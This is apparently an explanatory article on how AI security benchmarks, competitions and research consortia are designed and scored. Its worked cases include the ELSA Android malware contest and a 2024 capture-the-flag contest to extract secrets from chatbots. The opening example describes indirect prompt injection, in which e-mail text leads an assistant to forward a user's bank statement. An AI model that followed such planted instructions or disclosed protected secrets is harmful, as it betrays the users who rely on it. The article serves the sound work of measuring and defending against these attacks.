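# Organising AI security and safety benchmarks through competitions and research consortia

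## What benchmarks, competitions and consortia are, and why AI security uses them together

An AI benchmark is a fixed task with data, rules and a score that anyone can use to compare AI systems. In a competition, many teams attempt the same task under the same rules by a deadline, and the organisers rank them. A research consortium is a group of organisations committed to a joint programme of work by a grant, contract or membership agreement. Researchers who study how well AI systems withstand attacks rely on all three, often at once.

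The vocabulary is less settled than these definitions suggest. In *Competition platforms*, a survey of the websites that host such events, Ustyuzhanin and Carlens (2024) use "competition" only for events that a panel of judges decides. They call an event with a scoring formula and a full ranking a "challenge", but admit that product names do not follow this distinction (Kaggle, the largest host they cover, calls its events competitions). They also present the statistician David Donoho's description of the Common Task Framework, which combines public training data, a set of enrolled competitors with one common task, and a referee that automatically scores every entry on test data the competitors cannot see.

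### A small example

Suppose that two universities, a bank and a software company hold a joint grant to study e-mail assistants, meaning language models that read a person's inbox and act on it. They worry about indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a message and the assistant follows them against its user's interest. The partners first write a threat model, which states what the attacker wants (the user's bank statement, forwarded to an outside address), what the attacker knows (that the user has an assistant, but not which one) and what the attacker can do (send e-mail, nothing else). They then write 600 messages, publish 300 for practice and keep the rest as a hidden test set. As long as nobody leaks the hidden messages, participants cannot tune their systems to them, and the messages cannot enter a language model's training data and inflate its score, a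 problem researchers call contamination.

To gather evidence on the task, the partners open a three-month competition, and 25 teams submit defences. Of the 300 hidden messages, 100 carry a planted instruction and 200 are harmless. Against the winning defence, 4 of the 100 planted instructions work, an attack success rate of 4%. The same defence wrongly blocks 6 of the 200 harmless messages, a false positive rate of 3%. The organisers need both numbers because a defence that blocked all mail would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. An automated judge, a program that checks whether an attempt counts as a success, does the scoring. Here it only has to check the outbox for the bank statement. To check whether a reply gives away something confidential in other words, the organisers would probably use another language model, which makes mistakes of its own.

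After three months the teams disperse, but the messages, rules and scoring program remain as the benchmark. A group that builds a new assistant two years later can run it on the same 300 messages and compare the result with the original 25. The benchmark stays usable only if somebody keeps the server running, keeps the hidden messages secret and corrects wrong labels. The consortium has a grant for this work, which the competing teams have no particular reason to do.

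### Security, safety and the attacker who answers back

AI safety means preventing harm caused by an AI system, whether or not anyone is attacking it. AI security means protecting an AI system from people who attack or misuse it. If an AI assistant deletes an important message because it misread a request, that is a safety failure but not a security failure. If it deletes the message because it followed instructions in a stranger's e-mail, that is a security failure, though the harm to the user is the same. The two overlap a good deal. For example, a chatbot that someone tricks into explaining how to make a poison fails on both counts. The distinction hardly matters for many purposes, but it does matter for measurement.

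A photograph of a dog in an image-recognition test does not change as classifiers improve. If the test photographs are a fair sample of those a system will meet in use, the error rate on the test estimates the error rate in use, and a larger sample gives a more precise estimate. This reasoning fails when an attacker can respond to the defence. Suppose the winning defence in the e-mail competition looks for English phrases that ask for a file. An attacker who finds this out can write the instruction in Portuguese or spread it over two messages. This is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. The 4% figure is still correct for the 100 old messages, but it does not estimate this attacker's success rate.

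A little notation shows which way the error runs. Let $s(f,t,a)$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds against defence $f$ on task $t$, and 0 if it fails. A fixed benchmark pairs each of its $n$ tasks with an attack $b_t$ that somebody wrote before $f$ existed, and its score is

$$R_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} s(f,t,b_t).$$

An attacker with unlimited patience picks, for every task, whatever works best out of the whole set $A$ of attacks that the threat model allows:

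$$R_{\text{adaptive}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} \max_{a \in A} s(f,t,a).$$

Each $b_t$ is a member of $A$, so $R_{\text{adaptive}}$ is never smaller than $R_{\text{fixed}}$. A fixed list of attacks therefore gives a lower bound on the attacker's success rate, but no upper bound. If the scoring is right, a buyer can treat a result of 40% as reliable bad news, but a result of 4% is compatible with an adaptive success rate anywhere from 4% to 100%.

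Nobody can compute the maximum, since $A$ contains every e-mail that anyone could write, but organisers can get people to search for it. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its builders can count the failures and repair them. A competition, including the public kind where anyone may attack a live model, is one way to get a lot of red teaming from people who think differently. Some of the teams in a security competition therefore write the test, whereas in image recognition the organisers write it and the teams submit solutions. Codabench, an open-source platform for running benchmarks, has a general version of this, known there as an inverted benchmark, in which the organisers fix the algorithms and the participants submit difficult data. This covers only half of the security case, because the algorithms stay fixed, while real defenders can respond to attacks.

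A contest also seems to yield only a floor, and a less repeatable one. Twenty attackers over a weekend and five hundred over a month search very different amounts of $A$, so their success rates are not comparable even against the same defence. A fixed list takes little effort to rerun, allows two defences to be tested against identical attacks, and can show when a new version of a system is worse than the old one. There is therefore a case for using both. A contest finds attacks, a benchmark keeps the ones that worked, and a consortium lasts long enough to hold the contest again once defenders have adjusted to the list.

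### Shared evaluations before AI security

Most of this machinery is decades old, and organisers worked it out on problems where nobody was attacking anything.

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) began in 1992 as a test of search systems. NIST, the standards institute of the US Commerce Department, lists itself and the Department of Defense as co-sponsors. NIST's *A Brief History of TREC* credits Donna Harman and Charles Wayne with starting it as one of three evaluations within TIPSTER, a programme of the defence research agency DARPA. Wayne had already organised DARPA's speech research around the same method, in which NIST, as a neutral party, ran an objective test on shared data. TREC was open to groups that DARPA did not fund. Harman's *The Text Retrieval Conferences* reports 28 participants in November 1992 and 31 in August 1993. By 2003, NIST counted 93 groups from 22 countries. Language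 Log's *TREC* reports 11 tracks in 2025.

TREC's main contribution was common data. The first round had 2 gigabytes of text and 50 search topics, a collection that few groups could have put together alone. In each round, NIST supplies documents and questions, and participants run their own systems and return the top-ranked documents. NIST then pools the lists, judges the documents in them and scores every participant. Each round ends with a workshop, and the test collections stay available to anyone.

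Assessors could not realistically read the whole collection for each of the 50 topics, so pooling uses the competition entries to determine which documents they read. The answer key, which stays in use after the round, is therefore partly a product of the competition. A later system may get no credit for a good document that no earlier participant found. Collections of attacks have the same weakness, since they contain only what one year's attackers thought of. NIST reports that search systems became about twice as effective in TREC's first six years, though that is the organiser's own figure.

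In Europe the consortium came first and the competition grew inside it. PASCAL (Pattern Analysis, Statistical Modelling and Computational Learning) was an EU-funded "network of excellence". CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists a coordinator in Southampton and 56 participants, including groups in Haifa and Canberra. The stated objective was a "Europe-wide Distributed Institute" for machine learning, with better human-computer interfaces as the application, and it does not mention competitions. But the network had a Challenge programme with its own manager, according to LRI's *PASCAL*, a project page from one of the French partners. The same page dates the contract from December 2003 to February 2008. A successor, PASCAL2, followed without a break and ran until 28 February 2013, according to Idiap's *Pattern Analysis, Statistical Modelling and Computational Learning 2*. CORDIS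 records that PASCAL2 kept the Challenges programme. Together, the two grants gave the organisers a little over nine years, a long time for research funding.

This led to the PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) challenge, an image-recognition contest. The organisers' slides, *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Dataset and Challenge* (Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues), name the PASCAL network as its funder. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) dates its start to 2005, while the retrospective *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues) describes an annual event since 2006. By the last round, in 2012, systems had to identify which of twenty kinds of object, such as buses, cats and dining tables, a photograph contained and where they were.

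Keeping a test hidden took the VOC organisers a lot of work. Participants first received labelled images for developing their methods. They later received unlabelled test images and had about three months to send their answers to an evaluation server. The organisers accepted one entry per method and asked teams to run their programs on the test images only once. Otherwise a team could submit twenty variants and keep whichever happened to score best. Up to 2008, the organisers made an entirely new dataset for the main tasks every year, which kept the test images unseen but made scores hard to compare across years. From 2009 they kept the old images and added new ones, so that they could test methods from different years on the same images. Because earlier test images were now part of the current test, the organisers had to keep the old test labels secret indefinitely and limit how often anyone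 could submit results for past years.

Yearly rounds also let organisers fix flaws in a test, which they can't do if they run it only once. One VOC task asked what a person in a photograph was doing, and the organisers marked the person with a box. At the 2011 workshop someone objected that the shape of the box might help to distinguish walking and running from other actions, so a program could score points without understanding much of the picture. In 2012 Everingham and colleagues added a version that marked the person with a single point on the torso instead.

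ImageNet applied the same design on a much larger scale. The collection held 14,197,122 labelled photographs by August 2014, and from 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest on part of it. Russakovsky and colleagues, from Stanford, Michigan, MIT and North Carolina, say they followed VOC. In 2010, VOC had 19,737 images and 20 classes, while the ImageNet contest had 1,461,406 images and 1,000 classes. A small group of annotators could not label that many, so the organisers paid large numbers of online workers and designed checks on their answers. They also collected new test photographs that were not in the published collection. They released the test labels for the first year's contest but have kept later ones hidden. ImageNet still limits participants to two submissions a week, and its organisers were correcting the 2012 test set as late as October 2019.

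The standard score was the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among a system's five best guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning scores as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 (AlexNet, the neural network that turned the field towards deep learning), 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. A trained human gets about 5% wrong. After 2017 the organisers retired the classification track, which had largely served its purpose. Security benchmarks cannot finish in quite this way, because once a defence stops every attack on a list, the list is no longer informative and attackers can devise new attacks.

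### Who organises them

The organisers in these early cases were a standards body (NIST), a network of universities and research institutes (PASCAL) and a group of university researchers (ImageNet). ELSA, a later EU-funded network for secure and safe AI, followed PASCAL's model of a consortium that runs competitions. Organisers in AI security also include industry associations, companies that build advanced models, and government AI institutes that test them.

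A university can usually publish whatever it finds, but it rarely has access to the internals of a commercial model. A company can open its model to attackers and repair what they break, but it also has a product to sell. A government institute may get access that a university cannot, but it may also have findings it would rather not publish. A mixed consortium is an obvious way to combine these strengths, but when one partner is a company whose model is under test, the other partners have to settle who holds the hidden test set before the first entry arrives.

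## Turning a risk into a task that can be scored

Before organisers can run a competition on a risk such as "unsafe assistants" or "malicious apps", they have to turn it into a task in which a program gives each entry a score that improves as the danger shrinks. This takes five decisions, and organisers who don't consider one of them usually end up making it by accident.

1. Name the harm. It should be concrete enough that two people looking at the same evidence would agree on whether it happened. In the e-mail example, the harm is that the user's bank statement reaches an outside address.
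2. Write the threat model. Scores fall as the attacker knows more and may do more, so a score means little without it.
3. Choose the unit to score, such as one message, one user or one month of use.
4. Choose the winning metric. Teams will build for this number and may neglect everything else.
5. Add a condition that useless systems fail. A malware detector that flags every app, for example, catches all malware.

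The choice of unit can change the result a lot. Suppose that 4% of planted instructions work against an assistant, and that its user receives 20 of them in a month. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is $1-0.96^{20}$, or about 56%. For a user who mainly cares whether the bank statement gets out at all, 56% is the relevant number.

### A competition on malicious Android apps

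ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, made all five decisions for its Robust Android Malware Detection competition. The competition took place at SaTML 2025, an IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning held in Denmark on 9–11 April, according to *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, a notice from ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. The four organisers came from the University of Cagliari and CINI, an Italian consortium of universities.

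Harm occurs when a detector classifies a malicious app as benign and somebody installs it. *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, a page for entrants by Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, describes two ways this happens with detectors that use machine learning. Malware changes over the years until the detector no longer recognises it, and attackers make small changes to a malicious app so that the detector misses it.

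The rules required entries to rely on machine learning alone, without signatures or lists of known good and bad apps, and allowed them to examine an app's files but not run the app. One of the three tracks also required detectors to use the features of DREBIN, a 2014 detector that analyses an app's code and its manifest, the file that declares the app's components and the permissions it wants. Every permission, system call or network address that occurs in the training data becomes a yes-or-no feature. Each app is therefore represented by a vector of 1,461,078 zeros and ones, nearly all of them zeros. DREBIN's own classifier gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of those present.

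The organisers wrote a different threat model for each track.

In the feature track, an attack program edits the vector directly, without changing the app itself. The attacker knows which features the detector uses and can query the detector without limit. The program can change up to 100 features. It can add features of certain types but not remove them, because removing a permission that the app needs would break the app.

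In the altered-app track, the attack program edits the app file itself, and the attacker knows neither the model nor its features. This is slower but closer to what a criminal would have to do. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, who formalised such attacks, point out that there is no clear way to turn a feature vector back into a working program, so a vector that fools a detector may not match any app that someone could build.

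The drift track has no attacker. The organisers measure how well detectors trained on older apps classify newer ones. Such a test is useful because, according to *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a model that starts well may miss more and more malware if nobody monitors the drift and adapts the model to it.

### The data and the scoring rules

The training set contains 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, 25,000 from each year, with nine benign apps to every malicious one. For the two attack tracks, the test set contains 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from January 2020 to June 2022. All of them come from AndroZoo, a research collection of Android apps.

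The organisers labelled the apps using VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many antivirus engines. They counted an app as benign if no engine flagged it and as malicious if at least ten did. They discarded apps flagged by one to nine engines, to avoid false positives and "grayware", apps that are a nuisance without being clearly malicious. This gives cleaner labels but removes the apps a detector would probably struggle with most. A false positive rate from this test set therefore applies to apps that the antivirus industry already agrees on.

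The drift track has four test rounds. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025), the paper on the winning entry, gives 25,000 apps per round, while ELSA's repository describes 12,500 per half-year. These figures agree if each round covers two consecutive half-years, but then neighbouring rounds share half their apps and the four scores are not independent. The newest test apps, which stand in for future apps, were almost three years old when the contest took place.

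| Track | Winning metric | Tie-breaks, in order | Condition for entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered feature vectors | Share of malware caught after up to 100 changes | Share caught after 50 changes, after 25, and with none; then false positive rate | False positive rate of at most 1% |
| Altered apps | Share of malware caught after up to 100 changes | Share caught with no changes; then false positive rate | False positive rate of at most 1% |
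| Drift over time | Area under time, computed on F1 scores | None | None |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of malware that a detector catches and the share of its alarms that are correct, so it is low whenever either of them is low. The drift track therefore does not need a ceiling on false alarms. A detector that flagged everything would be right about only one app in ten, and its F1 would be about 0.18. Area under time is the average height of the curve that joins the F1 scores of successive rounds with straight lines, so a perfect detector scores 1.

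The attack tracks score each malicious app once, however many attempts the attack program needs. An app counts as missed if the program finds any permitted set of changes that gets it past the detector. This rule reflects the real risk, since a criminal needs only one version that works.

### What a 1% ceiling buys

A 1% ceiling on the false-alarm rate allows 50 false alarms on 5,000 benign apps. This rules out a detector that flags everything and limits what a team can gain by flagging at random. A program that flags 1% of apps at random meets the ceiling but catches only about 1% of the malware.

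Whether 1% is strict enough depends on how common malware is where the detector works. Let $\pi$ be the share of apps that are malicious, $t$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate. The share of flagged apps that really are malicious is then

$$P = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose a detector with $t = 78\%$ and $f = 1\%$, roughly the winner's figures on unaltered malware, scans 100,000 apps. If one app in ten is malicious, it correctly flags 7,800 of the 10,000 malicious apps and wrongly flags 900 of the 90,000 benign ones, so about 90% of its alarms are correct. If one app in a thousand is malicious, it correctly flags 78 and wrongly flags 999, so about 7% of its alarms are correct, and whoever checks them goes through roughly thirteen harmless apps for each malicious one. The same detector's F1 score drops from 0.83 to 0.13, so the F1 scores in the drift track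 hold only for the nine-to-one mixture that the organisers chose. An app store that has already removed most malware is presumably closer to one in a thousand than to one in ten.

An organiser can use the formula to calculate the highest false positive rate that is acceptable for a given use. For 90% of alarms to be correct when one app in a thousand is malicious, this detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.009%, or one false alarm in some 11,500 benign apps. A test set of 5,000 benign apps is too small to check this, because a detector exactly at the limit would produce less than half a false alarm on average. The required rate therefore determines the minimum size of the benign test set, and it's best to calculate that size before collecting the data.

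The choice of benign apps matters as well as their number. Song, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Behaviors*, tested detectors on harmless apps that ask for many permissions. Their own system wrongly flagged 13.0% of these apps, and the existing detectors they tested wrongly flagged between 54% and 80%. Their data differed from the contest's, so the same rates can't be assumed there. But a detector that wrongly flags under 1% of a broad sample of benign apps could still block a large share of permission-heavy ones, such as backup tools and messaging apps. An organiser can set a separate limit on false alarms for this group.

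### How the entries did

DeepTrust, from the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona, won the feature track. The scores below come from the winners' own paper. SecSVM, a baseline like DREBIN, uses the same features as DREBIN but spreads its weights more evenly, so no small group of features determines the outcome. SVM-CB limits the weight of features that are unstable over time. C-PCT is a neural network that learns from the data in chronological order and tries to preserve its earlier correct answers. SAdvNet is a component of DeepTrust that the team tested alone but did not enter separately.

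| Detector | False alarms | Malware caught, unaltered | 25 features changed | 50 changed | 100 changed | Altered apps | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% | 77.7% (not entered) | 0.782 |
| SecSVM (baseline) | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 11.7% | 0.771 |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 0.760 |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 35.8% | 0.616 |
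| DREBIN (baseline) | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.793 |
| SAdvNet (over the ceiling) | 1.70% | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% | – | – |

DREBIN caught 966 of the 1,250 malicious apps when they were unaltered, 6 after 25 changes, 1 after 50 and none after 100. Flagging 1% of apps at random would have done better on the last test. A buyer who saw only the results on unaltered malware would have thought DREBIN and DeepTrust were about equally good.

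The number of malicious apps that DeepTrust, the winner, detected fell from 979 to 249 at the strongest setting. It kept about a quarter of its detections, far more than any other entrant, but still missed four out of five malicious apps at that setting.

The system uses two neural networks with the same architecture but different training. SAdvNet trains heavily on altered examples, while the other network trains on them more lightly and raises fewer false alarms. An app goes to SAdvNet first, and the system flags the app if SAdvNet's malware score is at least 0.78. Otherwise the second network may decide, with the help of a component that has learned what benign apps look like. If neither network decides, the system applies a lower threshold of 0.5 to SAdvNet's score. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues reason that an attacker who keeps altering an app to lower its score does not know which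 network produced the score, and that a change that helps against one network may hurt against the other.

The limit on false alarms visibly affected this design. SAdvNet alone beats DeepTrust on unaltered malware and after 25 changes, but it raises 85 false alarms where the rules allow 50. It would not have qualified as a separate entry, although its 12.4% after 100 changes is more than double SecSVM's result. The team adjusted the full system's thresholds by hand to bring it under the limit, at 49 false alarms. Organisers should expect teams to use up whatever a condition allows, so they should set the limit at 0.5% if that is the rate they would prefer.

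Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues write that DeepTrust surpasses the next-best competitor by up to 266% in the feature track and up to 217% in the altered-app track. The first figure is correct, because DeepTrust's 0.1992 is 3.66 times its rival's 0.0544. In the altered-app track, DeepTrust's 0.7768 is 2.17 times its rival's 0.3584, so the gain is 117%, as the paper's results section states. DeepTrust was not an official competitor in that track. Its developers ran the test themselves and added the result.

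C-PCT has the best official score on altered apps, but it caught only 59% of unaltered malware in that track, against 75% for SecSVM and 77% for DREBIN, and it came last in the drift track. It leads because the winning metric counts only malware that the attack has altered. Detection of unaltered malware is used only to break ties between teams that catch exactly the same number of altered apps. An organiser who wants a detector for everyday use could instead make a minimum detection rate on unaltered malware a second condition of entry.

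DREBIN got the highest drift score, even though the feature attack had reduced its score to zero. If the organisers had averaged the tracks into one measure of "robustness", readers would not have seen that resistance to ageing does not guarantee resistance to an attacker. No entry reached an average of 80% on drift, whereas Tegegn and Rubin (2026) find that studies of Android malware classifiers typically report an F1 of around 95%.

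### What limits these results

Very few teams took part. Apart from the two baselines, only DeepTrust, C-PCT and SVM-CB met the ceiling in the feature track, with two versions of SVM-CB receiving identical scores. Some of the organisers co-wrote the papers that introduced C-PCT and SVM-CB, and Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues do not say who submitted these methods. Winning against so few entries is weak evidence that a method is the best available, though each detector's measured drop in performance doesn't depend on how many others entered. Sotgiu and colleagues offered each track's winners a small reward, consisting of an award ceremony and part of their travel costs.

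The attacks are a more serious limitation because the organisers fixed them in advance. The repository describes the feature-track attacker as someone who knows the model itself, but the attack program uses only the scores that the detector returns. It recombines and mutates a population of candidate changes and keeps those that lower the malware score. Someone who knew the model could tailor the attack to its design, for instance by attacking DeepTrust's two networks together. The 19.9% is therefore the detection rate against this program, and a better attacker could lower it.

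Participants also had the attack program, because the rules required them to run it on their own detectors and upload the results. The DeepTrust team chose its training settings partly by how well the networks withstood feature attacks of 25, 50 and 100 changes, the same sizes as in the contest. The rules allowed this. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (2025) warns that detectors trained on altered examples often fail against new attack strategies and may overfit to particular ones. A second attack that no participant had seen would have shown how much of DeepTrust's lead came from overfitting to the known attack.

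The test set was not hidden as it was in the e-mail example either. In the attack tracks, participants received benign and malicious apps in separate files, so they knew every label. The organisers instead relied on rules that required teams to train only on the training set and supply everything needed to reproduce their results, and they could re-evaluate any submission. In the drift track, where the test sets mix both kinds of app, they released labels only for the training data.

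Finally, the altered-app track works only if the altered apps are still malware. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include two of the contest's organisers, argues that earlier studies overestimated attack success because they checked that an altered app installed and ran, but not that it still did what its makers intended. The contest's attack program kept only changes that caused no errors when it built the app. Some of the apps that got past the detectors may therefore have been harmless, in which case the track's detection rates are too low.

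### When the entry condition is a proof

The malware contest measured security by attacking the entries. A contest at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference, used a different method. *NeurIPS 2023 Competition* (Tobaben, Souibgui and colleagues, 2024), a report by the contest's organisers and winners, describes systems that answer questions about scanned invoices, such as how much a customer owes and to which account. ELSA also funded this work.

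Companies that want to train such a system rarely have enough invoices of their own, and they can't simply pool them, because invoices contain names, account numbers and prices. Federated learning partly solves this. Each company trains the model on its own documents and sends only the changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. The contest simulated this with ten companies and 37,669 documents from 6,574 suppliers. But the updates are large, so sending them back and forth takes a lot of bandwidth, and both the updates and the finished model can reveal what was in the documents. The organisers made each of these two problems a separate track.

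In the communication track, teams competed to send the fewest bytes. They had to start from the organisers' pre-trained model and keep their answers nearly as good as those of the organisers' own solution. The organisers measured answer quality with a score between 0 and 1 that compares each answer with the correct text letter by letter, so a small misreading of the scan lowers the score only slightly. Their solution scored 0.8676 on the validation data, and they set the minimum 5% lower, at 0.8242. Entries that reached the minimum were ranked only by traffic. Tobaben and colleagues chose a single metric because the trade-off between quality and traffic is not linear, and nobody knew how to weight the two in a sum.

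A team from Carnegie Mellon University won by using 0.38 gigabytes, over 99% less than the 44.65 used by the organisers' solution. The team froze most of the model and trained 3.4 million parameters instead of 250 million. Its answers scored 0.8566 on the secret test set, a little below the organisers' 0.8873. The runners-up used 10.01 gigabytes and scored 0.8891, slightly better than the organisers. If the rules had ranked teams by answer quality, the runners-up would have finished ahead of the Carnegie Mellon team.

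The privacy track ranked entries by quality, provided they met a privacy condition. The organisers required a mathematically guaranteed upper bound on what any attacker could learn from the trained model, even with methods not yet invented. Measuring privacy by attacking the models would have given only a lower bound on the danger, as any list of attacks does.

The guarantee is differential privacy. Let $M$ be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ only in that one of them lacks all the documents of one supplier. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

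$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small, the trained model looks almost the same whether or not the supplier's invoices were in the data, so nobody can learn much about that supplier from the model. Teams had to meet the condition at $\varepsilon = 1$, 4 and 8, each time with $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$, 55 at $\varepsilon = 4$ and almost 3,000 at $\varepsilon = 8$. The organisers still class the loosest level, $\varepsilon = 8$, as reasonable.

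Differential privacy often protects single records, which in this case are single invoices. The organisers decided this would be too weak, because an attacker could combine traces from many invoices of the same supplier. They made the supplier the unit of protection instead, which is harder to protect.

A training program gets the guarantee by limiting how far any one supplier's documents can move the model and then adding random noise, which makes the answers worse. Ragul N and Rintu Kutum of Ashoka University won with scores of 0.5854, 0.6121 and 0.6225 from the strictest level to the loosest, about 10 or 11 points above the organisers' solution each time. They too trained only a small part of the model, which reduces the noise required. Loosening the guarantee from $\varepsilon = 1$ to $\varepsilon = 8$ gained them less than 4 points, while the best score without any guarantee, 0.8891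 in the communication track, was another 27 points higher. The contest therefore measured how much provable privacy lowered scores on this task in 2023, and the drop was large.

The value of a proof depends on how well people check it. Each team submitted a proof and source code with its model, and several organisers reviewed them separately, paying most attention to the code that limits the updates and adds noise to them. A small mistake there can void the guarantee even if the proof is correct. Tobaben and colleagues could do this by hand because most of the proofs followed the organisers' own and the privacy track had received only six submissions by May 2024, although the contest had 382 registrations. They say that manual review would not scale to a large field. Automatic audits could help find errors but cannot prove that a method is private. The guarantee also covers only the training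 documents, so a system could satisfy it and still mishandle an invoice that a customer uploads later.

### Matching the contest to the question

The organisers of the invoice contest ran no attacks of their own, but they planned a further event at SaTML 2025 in which teams would attack the models from the first one, and they set aside a separate part of the data for it. This sequence is sensible because the first event measured how useful a model can be under a given guarantee, and the second would measure what a determined attacker can get out of it. It is safer to write down the question first and then choose a form of contest that can answer it than to choose a form because the organisers have run it before or a platform supports it, as sometimes happens.

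| Question | Form of contest | What the organisers score | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do systems compare on the same known cases, and is a new version worse than the old one? | Fixed dataset | Errors on identical items for every entry, as in the malware drift track | Attacks that someone devises after the data are final |
| Does a defence hold against people who study it and adapt? | Attackers against defenders | How many attacks each defence stops, and how many defences each attacker breaks | Attacks that need more time or skill than the entrants had |
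| In what ways can people make a working model misbehave? | Live red teaming | Failures that the organisers can confirm, often with credit for new kinds | How often the same failures happen in ordinary use |
| Can anyone build a system, or a test, that does not exist yet? | Prize for a built system or a new benchmark | Performance on a final task, or the verdict of judges | Good ideas from teams that cannot afford to build them |

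## Running a contest between attackers and defenders

In a two-sided contest, some teams submit defences and others try to break them, so the organisers don't have to write the attacks. In the ELSA malware contest, by contrast, every team had the attack program in advance, and nobody had a reason to make the DeepTrust defence fail. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues consider a two-sided contest weaker evidence than a mathematical proof but better evidence than a test by a defence's own developers, because both sides want to win.

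### The format, step by step

1. The defenders submit a protected system.
2. The organisers check that it still does its ordinary work, and reject it if it doesn't.
3. The attackers try to break the systems that remain.
4. The organisers score both sides from the same results.

Suppose that three teams, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each protect a chatbot that holds a secret code, and each attacks the other two. If team $i$ extracts the code from defence $d$ after opening $c$ chats with it, and $n$ teams in total have broken that defence by the end, team $i$ receives

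$$S_{i,d} = \max(0,\; 1050 - 50c)\times 0.85^{\,n}.$$

A team that never gets the code scores zero. A defence starts with a value of 1 and loses 15% of its value each time another team breaks it, so it is worth $0.85^{\,n}$ after $n$ breaks. This rule comes from a 2024 contest described below, but leaves out that contest's bonus for speed. The unprotected chatbot answers 80 of 100 ordinary questions correctly, and the organisers require at least 75.

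| Team | Ordinary questions answered | Its defence fell to | Defence value | It broke | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 78 | Birch, Cedar | 0.72 | Birch's defence, in 5 chats | 800 × 0.85 = 680 |
| Birch | 77 | Alder | 0.85 | Alder's defence, in 3 chats | 900 × 0.7225 = 650 |
| Cedar | 31 | Nobody | 1.00, but disqualified | Alder's defence, in 11 chats | 500 × 0.7225 = 361 |

Nobody broke Cedar's defence, but it refuses most questions, so Birch wins the defence prize. Birch needed fewer chats than Alder, but Alder wins the attack prize because it broke a defence that Cedar couldn't break.

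Under this rule, a third team's late success can swap the order of the other two. If Cedar had given up on Alder's defence, Birch would have scored 900 × 0.85 = 765 and beaten Alder. This probably matters less with dozens of teams, but teams that secretly cooperate could use it to push a rival down, so the rules should forbid such cooperation.

### Altered photographs, 2017

Google Brain, a research group at Google, organised a contest for the 2017 NeurIPS conference, then called NIPS. Defenders submitted image classifiers. Attackers submitted programs that slightly change a photograph to make a classifier mislabel it. In a harder track, the programs had to make the classifier give one particular wrong label. The organisers capped the size of the change and did not let attackers query the classifiers they would face. They received 107 defences, 91 attacks for the first track and 65 for the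 harder one, and ran every defence against every attack on 5,000 newly collected photographs that they had kept secret.

A defence's score was its average accuracy over all attacks. With $A$ for the set of attacks, $N$ for the number of photographs, $I_k$ for a photograph and $y_k$ for its correct label,

$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[\,d(a(I_k))=y_k\,\big],$$

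where the bracket is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. An attack's score was the share of cases in which it fooled a classifier. After the contest, the organisers also calculated each defence's accuracy against the single attack that hurt it most.

| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
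| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organisers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won the defence track and both attack tracks. Its raw score implies that 145 attack programs counted, so an attack that cut its accuracy from 95% to 12% lowered its average by only about 0.6 percentage points. A real attacker who found that program would use it every time. On the worst-case measure, the defence in 24th place was the best in the field. Even this measure somewhat favours defenders, because an attacker could pick a different program for each photograph. The average measures how a defence does against an attacker drawn at random from the entrants, which few buyers want to know, and every weak attack entered raises it.

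### A secret in a chatbot, 2024

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that followed the four steps above. The organisers placed a six-character secret in the hidden instructions of two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 70B. Defenders could add their own instructions and two filters on the model's output. Of the 163 registered teams, 39 submitted a total of 72 defences, of which the organisers accepted 44.

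Attackers first practised as much as they liked on the finished defences, which held random secrets. In the scored stage, each defence's secret was fixed, a team lost 50 points for every chat, and it had ten guesses per defence. The first teams to break a defence received up to 200 extra points. The organisers phased this bonus in over the first days so that a team's time zone would matter less. Each team got $20 in credit for queries. The three best attacks and three best defences won cash prizes funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy and travel grants from ELSA.

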